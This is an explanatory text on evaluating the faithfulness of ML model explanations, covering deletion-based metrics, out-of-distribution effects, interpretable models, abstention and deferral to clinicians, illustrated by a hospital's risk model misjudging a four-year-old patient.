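The hospital can test any explanation of the four-year-old's 10% the way scientists test a theory, by using it to predict something nobody has yet observed. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with nectar nearly 30 centimetres deep. He predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue that long, and more than forty years later someone found it. The paper adds that a curve fitted to past results can also predict well without explaining anything, so a successful prediction is necessary but not sufficient.

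### The procedure

The first step is to work out what the explanation implies about a particular input that nobody used to form it, and to write this down before running the model. "The child box mattered" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it. In the toy model, three more exact explanations all give the right score of 0.1 for a child with severity 0.5:

- Ticking the box subtracts 0.4 from the score.
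- Ticking the box cuts the weight on severity to a fifth.
- The network gives every unfamiliar record the average risk, 0.1.

The next step is to choose inputs for which the explanations imply different predictions. A good input preserves the proposed reason for the original prediction and changes the features that the other explanations depend on.

| | Box unticked, severity 0.5 | Box ticked, severity 1 |
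|---|---|---|
| Box subtracts 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Box cuts the weight on severity to a fifth | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Unfamiliar records get the average | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **The model's output** | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Unticking the box can't distinguish between the three explanations because they all imply the same result. Raising the severity rules out two of them. The remaining explanation could still fail on other inputs, so the hospital should also try other severities and change other measurements.

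Li and colleagues also chose new bracket strings on which the counting rule and the nesting rule disagree, because the two rules agree on every familiar string. Tests on familiar strings also failed to reveal the faults of the simplified bracket networks, and the effects of ablation on those strings were poor predictors of its effects on new ones.

After running the model, the hospital needs a baseline for the result, because an explanation can get predictions right by luck or because the task is easy. One baseline is a random explanation of the same form and size. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) deletes randomly chosen words, as many on average as the real explanations delete. If the hospital wants to forecast which answers are wrong, the explanation also has to predict errors better than the model's output confidence does. Huang's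 causal method did so on most tasks but not all.

A third comparison is with a predictor that has no explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed version. It then predicts again with the explanation, and any improvement is due to the explanation.

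*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied this comparison to language models' explanations of their own mistakes and unusual behaviour. Five other language models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, acted as readers. The original models' explanations did not improve the readers' predictions. After further training, the models' explanations improved the weak readers' predictions but worsened those of the strong readers. Another 2026 study, by Mayne and colleagues, had found a benefit, but its models were explaining classifications of tabular records.

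### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For feature attribution, the usual tests delete parts of the input. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two such measures for text in 2020, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses them for language models. Let x be the full text, R the words that the explanation ranks highest, and p the probability the model gives to its original answer. Then

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone),

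comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R).

Sufficiency should be low because the important words alone should support the answer, and comprehensiveness should be high because removing those words should reduce that support. The answer stays fixed throughout, even if the model would choose a different one for the shortened text, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) specifies for comprehensiveness.

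Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "low risk" for the note "Four-year-old, breathing fast, oxygen normal". An attribution method selects "four-year-old", and random selection gives "breathing fast".

| Words chosen | p with only these words | Sufficiency | p without them | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four-year-old" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "breathing fast" | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.93 | −0.03 |

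The attribution does better on both measures. With longer texts, researchers repeat the calculation for several shares of the words, such as the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the results. Comprehensiveness can still miss an important word if other words in the text convey the same information. If the note also mentioned a nursery school, deleting "four-year-old" might barely change the prediction.

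### Why deletion is a problem

No nurse would write a note consisting only of "breathing fast", so the test relies on the model's prediction for an input unlike its training data. Deletion can also make an unfamiliar input familiar. Without "four-year-old", the girl's note reads like an adult's, so the comprehensiveness score compares the model's prediction for an unfamiliar input with its prediction for a familiar one.

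Earlier researchers had objected that when replacing words in an input lowers a model's confidence, nobody can tell whether the loss of those words or the strangeness of the new input caused the drop. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the cause is clear for a single trained model, because someone replaced the words and the prediction changed. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on an input unlike any in training, the prediction depends heavily on the random seed and the developers' settings.

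They illustrate this with a model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To score a word, a program replaces it with a placeholder that never appears in the training data and measures how much the model's probability of "positive" drops. Suppose the model gives "superb" a probability of 0.95. If it gives the placeholder 0.90, "superb" gets a score of 0.05. If the model were trained with another seed, the placeholder might get 0.20 and the score would be 0.75, although both models learned the same thing about "superb". The placeholder's probability is arbitrary in the same way as the toy model's weight c.

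Their remedy is to train the model on shortened texts too. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on full texts by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. When the researchers removed words at random, the retrained models' accuracy held up better than ordinary models' accuracy, by as much as 22.9 points.

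Retraining also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing a word. In ordinary models, replacing the word with the placeholder or stopping the network from attending to it worked best. Filling the gap with likely words from a language model often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did. This seems to weaken the case for realistic replacement, although a fluent substitute can change what a sentence means, so the lost accuracy isn't purely a sign of unfamiliarity.

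Explanations of the retrained models often scored worse. Hase and colleagues ran a random search, which tries many random choices of words and keeps the one with the best score. On a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 56 out of 100 for ordinary models but only 32 for retrained ones. According to the researchers, fragments that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the model has never seen fragments in training. The ordinary models' high scores therefore came partly from the deletions.

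Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. The only method that consistently beat random search was Hase and colleagues' own, which starts from ten random choices of words and keeps making small changes that improve the score. They recommend it for retrained models. But because the method searches for the best score, that score can't serve as an independent test of its explanations, which need checking in some other way. On one dataset, the fragments it found left the ordinary models about 21 points more confident than the full texts did, so it is hard to interpret those fragments as the models' reasons.

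The remedy would work less well for the hospital's model on a child's note than it does for familiar texts. Retraining produces a different model, so explaining its predictions may not explain the original 10%. The shortened copies would also be made from adults' notes, so fragments of a child's note would still be unfamiliar.

### Reviews from another source

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) measured how these scores change when the full text is already unfamiliar. They trained the language model BERT to judge the sentiment of reviews from one source, then tested it on that source and two others. They did this for six sources and scored five attribution methods. They also divided the loss of confidence by the loss when the whole text is blank, and rescaled both measures so that higher is better.

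They had expected attributions to become less faithful on new sources, but comprehensiveness rose in 41 of the 60 comparisons, while sufficiency rose in only 21. The rise in comprehensiveness is not enough to show that attributions often become more faithful on unfamiliar text, because the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words also rose in 10 of 12 cases. The table shows comprehensiveness for the model trained on Yelp reviews.

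| Reviews tested | Random words | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with a reference value. Its lead over random words is 0.04 in every row, so its apparent steady improvement has nothing to do with which words it chose. One likely reason for the improvement is that the model's predictions are less stable on new sources, so deleting almost any words has more effect. In another case, a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, three of the five methods did no better than random words.

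Scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, was the exception, beating random words and every other method on both familiar and new sources. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method on a new source only if it beats random words, and they treat a larger lead as a sign of greater faithfulness. Beating random words is a sensible minimum, but the lead is not a pure measure of faithfulness because these models had no training on shortened texts.

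### Scores that differ between models

Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues report in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* that explanation quality is much poorer on out-of-distribution (OOD) samples. They trained many models on the same kind of records, varying the starting weights and the subset of training records, and compared the models' feature scores. On US census data, the variance of Shapley values between models was 0.39 for OOD records and 0.07 for other records. The variance was also roughly twice as high on OOD records for integrated gradients, but it was no higher for SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the input.

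However, these researchers counted a record as OOD if the models were unusually uncertain about it, which mainly meant that their predictions for it varied widely. This nearly guarantees the result for Shapley values because the scores are complete, so models that make different predictions for a record will usually give it different scores. Each set of scores may still be correct for its own model, as it would be for two toy models with different values of c.

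The study also measured faithfulness directly, as the correlation between a feature's score and the change in the prediction when the researchers hid that feature. For exact Shapley values, the correlation was 0.00 on ordinary records and −0.01 on OOD ones, so by this measure the scores were about equally bad on both. The study is good evidence that the scores for an uncertain record depend on which model someone trained, but weak evidence that they describe that model less faithfully.

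### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, which Michal Štefánik, Philipp Mondorf and colleagues organised in 2026, is a public competition in predicting how models perform on altered inputs. Each case consists of a language model and an olympiad-level mathematics problem that the model solves correctly. Entrants submit a program that classifies the answer as robust or spurious, where robust means that the model would still succeed on altered versions of the problem. The program may use the model's weights, activations and output probabilities.

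Some alterations rephrase the problem, rename its variables, move the same mathematics to another setting, or add irrelevant facts or typing errors. Experts also make some problems harder to interpret without changing the answer, and make others impossible to solve, in which case a correct response identifies the problem as unsolvable. Even mild changes can lower accuracy. For example, rephrasing one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on it from 100% to 60%.

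The organisers tested two baselines on an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on confidence signals during the model's written reasoning was right 69% of the time (±10 points), but the margins are too wide to be sure that it is better than the probe.

The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for later that month. As of 5 December, the newest results are in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, by a team of entrants (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026). The team trained probes on 497 unlabelled problems to predict how long one reference model would reason about each problem, and treated answers to the easier problems as robust. On the hidden validation cases, these predictions were correct for 10 of 14 in the small-model track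 and 14 of 21 in the main track. Always giving the same answer for each model was correct for 9 and 12, respectively. Random guessing would do at least as well as the probes about 9% of the time in either track.

On 34 labelled cases from small models, the probes were right 28 times, a rule based on problem length 24 times, and fixed answers 18 times. This was not an independent test, because the team had used the same cases to decide that easier problems are more robust. They also shifted one model's activations along the probe's direction, and the length of its reasoning did not change. They tried only one direction at one strength, but the result provides no evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

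### How a test can mislead

Tests like these can go wrong in several ways, and most of the faults leave a sign that a further comparison can reveal.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Almost any explanation would score well | A random explanation scores about as well |
| Deletions take the model outside its training data | The score depends on the seed or on how one removes words |
| The reader can predict the output without help | Leaving out the explanation makes little difference |
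| The explanation gives away the answer | An explanation that only names the predicted class wins |
| Researchers picked the best of many attempts | The advantage shrinks on data that played no part in the choice |
| The labels record something else | One kind of alteration decides most of them |
| Success requires no knowledge of the particular model | Different models get the same labels |
| The pattern is specific to one set of inputs | It weakens or reverses on another |

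In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models, acting as readers, to predict a text classifier's outputs. The classifier was wrong on half the test texts, so a reader that always gave the correct class would score 0.5. On several datasets, readers that knew only the names of the classes scored above 0.7, so they correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations made only a small difference. One method linked the class "dentist" to words about teeth and dentistry, and another presented words about professors and scholarship as evidence against that class, but readers scored 0.712 with either method.

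An earlier protocol replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 1" to stop readers from solving the task themselves. Under this protocol, a fake method that explained each prediction by naming the predicted class beat all the concept-based methods, because it revealed which label stood for which class. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a fake method in every comparison and using more cases in which the classifier is wrong. For the hospital, this means testing explanations on children for whom the model's score is medically odd, because a doctor could guess a sensible score without any explanation.

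The 58% baseline in the mathematics challenge was the best result from any layer of the network. Ishraq and colleagues found that the probes averaged 50.1% across layers, and reached 55.2% when the layer was chosen using separate data. They made a similar mistake by picking the best of twelve measures of how familiar a problem's wording was to the model. That measure had an AUC-ROC of 0.87 on labelled cases but got only 4 of the 14 hidden cases right. A simpler measure that had failed their check on the labelled cases got 10 right.

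Their analysis also raises doubts about what the challenge's labels measure. The challenge labels an answer spurious if any one kind of alteration to the problem lowers accuracy by at least 25 points. In a sample of olympiad problems, the alteration that led to this label was most often the one that made the problem impossible, although this estimate is based on only seven problems. The labels may therefore depend largely on whether a model checks the premises it is given. A method that correctly identified sound reasoning about the original problem could still predict the wrong label.

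The labels also agreed in all 20 pairs where the organisers had labelled two small models on the same problem. An entrant could therefore succeed by judging the problem, without learning anything about the model. Problems on which similar models behave differently would be a better test of an explanation of one model.

The link between easy problems and robust answers reversed on a second set of mathematics problems, where the probe's AUC-ROC fell from 0.88 to 0.35. Moving a problem to another setting determined most of the robustness labels in that set, and the people who prepared it had made this change more often to easy problems than to hard ones. An investigator who had tested the rule on only one set would have been confident in it but wrong about the other set.

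## What to do when no explanation can be relied on

Even if every explanation of the 10% prediction for the four-year-old fails these tests, the hospital still has to decide what to do about her. It could replace the network with a model people can understand, retrain the network so its explanations are more reliable, leave the answer to a doctor, or keep records like hers away from the model.

### Models that people can read

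Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision has serious consequences, people should build models that need no separate explanation. Such a model might be a short list of rules, a points score, or an additive model, which adds up one curve per measurement:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Rudin argues that a surrogate that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, and that any other surrogate must be wrong for some inputs. If it is wrong for one input in ten, nobody knows which of its explanations to trust. This argument is weaker against explanations that describe only part of what a model does, such as a measured change in its output, because these can be incomplete without being wrong.

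Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Shorter forms are also less likely to contain mistakes. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, independently, 73% of forms with 130 factors contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

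Rudin expects accurate, readable models to exist for many tasks because of the Rashomon set, the set of all models that fit the data about equally well. If this set is large, it probably includes a readable model. Underspecification helps here, but the readable model may give the four-year-old a completely different score from the network's.

Rudin also proposes banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists, and adds that few black boxes would then remain in use for these decisions.

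### What readability costs

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as hospital records. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on 13 real datasets of this kind. Black boxes averaged an AUC-ROC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model.

Selbæk and Hammer think their results weigh somewhat against Rudin's position. They rebuilt predictions from the black boxes' SHAP scores alone, and these reached 0.895, so a user could keep the more accurate model and learn nearly as much from its explanations as from the additive model. However, the rebuilt predictions accounted for only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' own outputs. They also dropped a dataset on which one explanation failed so badly that it dominated the averages. They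 tested everything on held-out records from the same sources, so their evidence doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues more modestly against Rudin that explanations of single predictions can suggest hypotheses for people to test.

Readable models lose more accuracy when measurements interact in complicated ways, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), although additive models remain competitive on small tables. Newer designs narrow the gap. The readable network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched XGBoost, a popular black box made of decision trees, on two datasets and fell slightly below it on four. But XGBoost may no longer be the strongest model to compare against, since recent neural networks did as well as such trees or better in *TabArena* (2025), a comparison of 16 models on 51 tasks.

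For photographs, Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. They are roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. As with explanation by example, the closest match to an unfamiliar image may be a poor one.

Language models are the hardest case. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, which scores each possible next word mostly by adding up contributions from at most 160 concepts. It averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 60.0 for Llama 3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, two older models trained with more computing power. The gap was wider among the versions trained to follow instructions, which scored 33.6, 55.4 and 51.7 respectively on a different set of benchmarks. Only 32 of the 160 concepts have names, and a large ordinary network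 still determines how active each concept is. A reader can therefore see that a concept contributed to an answer, but not why an unfamiliar prompt activated it.

### Readable models on unfamiliar inputs

Black-box models lose much of their advantage over simpler models outside the training data. In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022) compared random forests and neural networks with linear models that used a single feature, such as a formula combining the cement and water in a concrete mix. They used nine scientific datasets and tested the models first on randomly chosen records, then on whole clusters of records unlike those used for training.

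| Test records | Linear model | Black boxes | Share of tests the black boxes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% |
| Unfamiliar clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | 60% |

The comparison slightly favours the linear models, because the researchers chose each formula from 500,000 candidates with a separate group of records that the black boxes never used. Neither kind of model (0.81 and 0.77) did much better than guessing the average.

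A readable model can be just as wrong as a black box on unfamiliar inputs, but a person can see in advance what it will do. For example, Rudin's three rules predict an arrest for an 18-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a 17-year-old boy with three, and anyone who reads the rules can see this before using them on a 17-year-old.

A linear model trained on the hospital's adult records also has a weight for the child box, and training leaves that weight at its starting value, just as it left c in the toy network. But the linear model's weights are in a short list, so a doctor who read "subtract 0.4 if the patient is a child" could ask which patients that number came from, find that there were none, and delete it.

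However, people may not notice such things unprompted. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights, which included $350,000 for each bathroom. For a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high, and people who could see the weights corrected it less than those who couldn't. The difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the flat was unusual. The researchers suspect that the extra detail overwhelmed people. A readable model therefore works better alongside a check that flags unfamiliar inputs.

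### Training for consistent explanations

The hospital could instead keep a black box and train it so that its explanations vary less between data sources. Li, Qiao and colleagues tried this in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (2023), using about 11,000 wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. They tested on each location in turn after training on the other three.

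Their method pairs two training photographs, x and x′, that show the same kind of animal at different locations. It blends them in proportions τ and 1 − τ, and blends their saliency maps g(x) and g(x′) in the same proportions. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ · D[ g(τx + (1 − τ)x′), τg(x) + (1 − τ)g(x′) ] + γ · (‖g(x)‖₁ + ‖g(x′)‖₁),

where D measures the difference between the map of the blended photograph and the blend of the two maps. Without the last term, the network could satisfy the second by spreading importance evenly over every pixel, so the last term penalises the total size of the maps.

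To measure faithfulness, the researchers started with a blurred photograph and restored its pixels in order of importance. The score is higher if the network's support for the right answer recovers quickly. With ordinary training, the score was 0.778 on familiar locations and 0.584 on new ones. Their method raised the score on new locations to 0.644 and accuracy there from 46.1% to 53.0%. The accuracy gain ranged from 0.2 percentage points at one location to 14.3 at another. The faithfulness gain is harder to interpret, because half-blurred photographs are unusual inputs and the retrained network may simply classify them better.

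An explanation method can be consistent without being faithful. A program that returned the same map for every photograph would be perfectly consistent but explain nothing. In the wildlife tests, a rival method reduced inconsistency by 61% compared with ordinary training, but its faithfulness score was only 0.298. Li and colleagues also tested each of their penalties separately on everyday photographs from an unfamiliar collection.

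| Training | Inconsistency | Faithfulness | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.758 | 74.6% |
| Consistency penalty only | 0.91 | 0.756 | 78.1% |
| Size penalty only | 0.36 | 0.698 | 71.2% |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.772 | 80.2% |

The most consistent network in the table gave the least faithful explanations and the fewest correct answers. The ranking by consistency is uncertain, though, because the paper's main results show a much larger drop in inconsistency for the full method on the same collection. For an unfamiliar input, consistency can even be a bad sign. The toy network treats severity differently in children and adults, so faithful explanations for the two groups have to differ too.

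### When to abstain

A model can also decline to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of rejecting a case. With the rewards from Kang and colleagues' image experiment (1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining), an answer that is right with probability p earns on average

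p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−4) = 5p − 4,

which is above zero only if p is above 80%.

The rule works if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Each such answer then earns 0.5 points on average. If the model is also 90% confident on unfamiliar patients but right only 60% of the time, it will still answer under the rule, and each of those answers will lose 1 point on average. The hospital's total stays positive until a third of the confident answers concern unfamiliar patients, so someone checking only the average could miss the problem.

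For the four-year-old, a 10% risk of death means the model predicts survival with 90% confidence, so the rule lets it answer. The toy network with c = 0.8 gives her a 90% risk, so it predicts death with the same confidence. Both predictions pass the threshold, but one must be wrong.

In selective prediction, a model uses a threshold to decide which inputs to answer, and the share it answers is called its coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real models with an ideal one that abstains first on the inputs it would get wrong. If a model is right on 75% of all inputs, the ideal version could answer 75% of them without an error. At 90% coverage, it would be right on 83% of the inputs it answered.

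Rabanser and Papernot found that rescaling a model's confidence made it better calibrated but hardly changed which answers the model kept when it could abstain, because the ranking of answers by confidence stayed almost the same. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking. When they tested models on corrupted photographs, or on tissue slides from a new hospital, results moved further from the ideal, and abstaining no longer left the model with the easy inputs. They recommend combining abstention with a method for detecting distribution shift.

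A threshold for accepting a model's answers can guarantee a limit on their error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses questions with known answers to calculate an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers, then accepts as many as a chosen error rate allows. The guarantee applies only to new questions from the same source, so it doesn't cover children if the threshold was set using data from adults.

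Developers can also train a language model to abstain. But *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent benefit of this training came largely from better answers, and that models improved little at choosing when to abstain.

### Handing over to a person

Abstaining scores zero in this scheme, but handing the case to a doctor may score higher. If the doctor is right 90% of the time, handing over scores 0.5 points on average, ignoring the doctor's time. The model should then answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

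The doctor should make a judgment before seeing the model's answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw a model's inflated price for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms estimated its price less accurately than people who had no model. In another experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model's, and those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than in earlier experiments. The participants were members of the public, so the effect on doctors may differ.

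### Refusing inputs and collecting data

The simplest protection is to restrict what the model accepts. The hospital's software could reject any form with the child box ticked, any weight above 400 kilograms and any measurement far outside the range in the records. These checks don't need an estimate of confidence, and anyone can read them. They catch only the problems somebody thought of, so the hospital would still need a detection score for unusual combinations. They can also be too strict. For example, an age limit of 97 would reject a 98-year-old patient.

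Refusing to make predictions for children does not improve the model, so the hospital might also collect data on them. Rabanser and Papernot suggest giving more weight in training to records that resemble the new inputs. That could help with patients over 90 if the training data includes a few, but it has no children's records to weight.

The number of new records needed depends on the question. If the true risk for children of a given severity is about 10%, the hospital needs roughly 140 such children to estimate it within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Checking the 80% rule takes fewer children. If the model gave confident answers about 14 randomly chosen children and all were right, the hospital could be 95% confident that the model's error rate on such answers is below 20%. If one answer was wrong, the hospital would need 22 children to reach the same conclusion.

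### Deciding about the four-year-old

The girl is in the hospital with a severity of 0.5. The table shows what each option would do for her today in the toy network with c = −0.8.

| Option | Result today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model, with the child box deleted | A risk of 50%, from her severity alone | Evidence that children face the same risk as adults |
| Retraining for consistent explanations | A new figure that still depends on an untrained weight | Records of children |
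| Abstaining below 80% confidence | The network answers, because it is 90% confident | A check of its confidence on children |
| Refusing forms with the child box ticked | A doctor estimates her risk | A doctor with time to do it |

Retraining fails because it would use only adults' records. On those records, the child box has a slope of zero whatever the value of c, so neither penalty can change c. The confidence rule fails because it also depends on c. The networks with c = −0.8 and c = 0.8 give opposite answers about the child, so one earns 1 point and the other loses 4, an average of −1.5. The readable model's assumption is at least visible. That model would also abstain under the 80% rule, since it puts her risk at 50%, but only because her severity happens to be 0.5. It would put the risk for another child with severity 0.1 at 10%, and answer.

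The hospital should therefore refuse the form and ask a paediatrician to estimate her risk without seeing the model's 10% estimate. If her parents have already seen that figure and ask about it, the hospital can tell them that the model gives 50% with the box unticked and 10% with it ticked, and that it was not trained on any children's records. The hospital should also record what happens to her, as the first of the 140 cases it needs.
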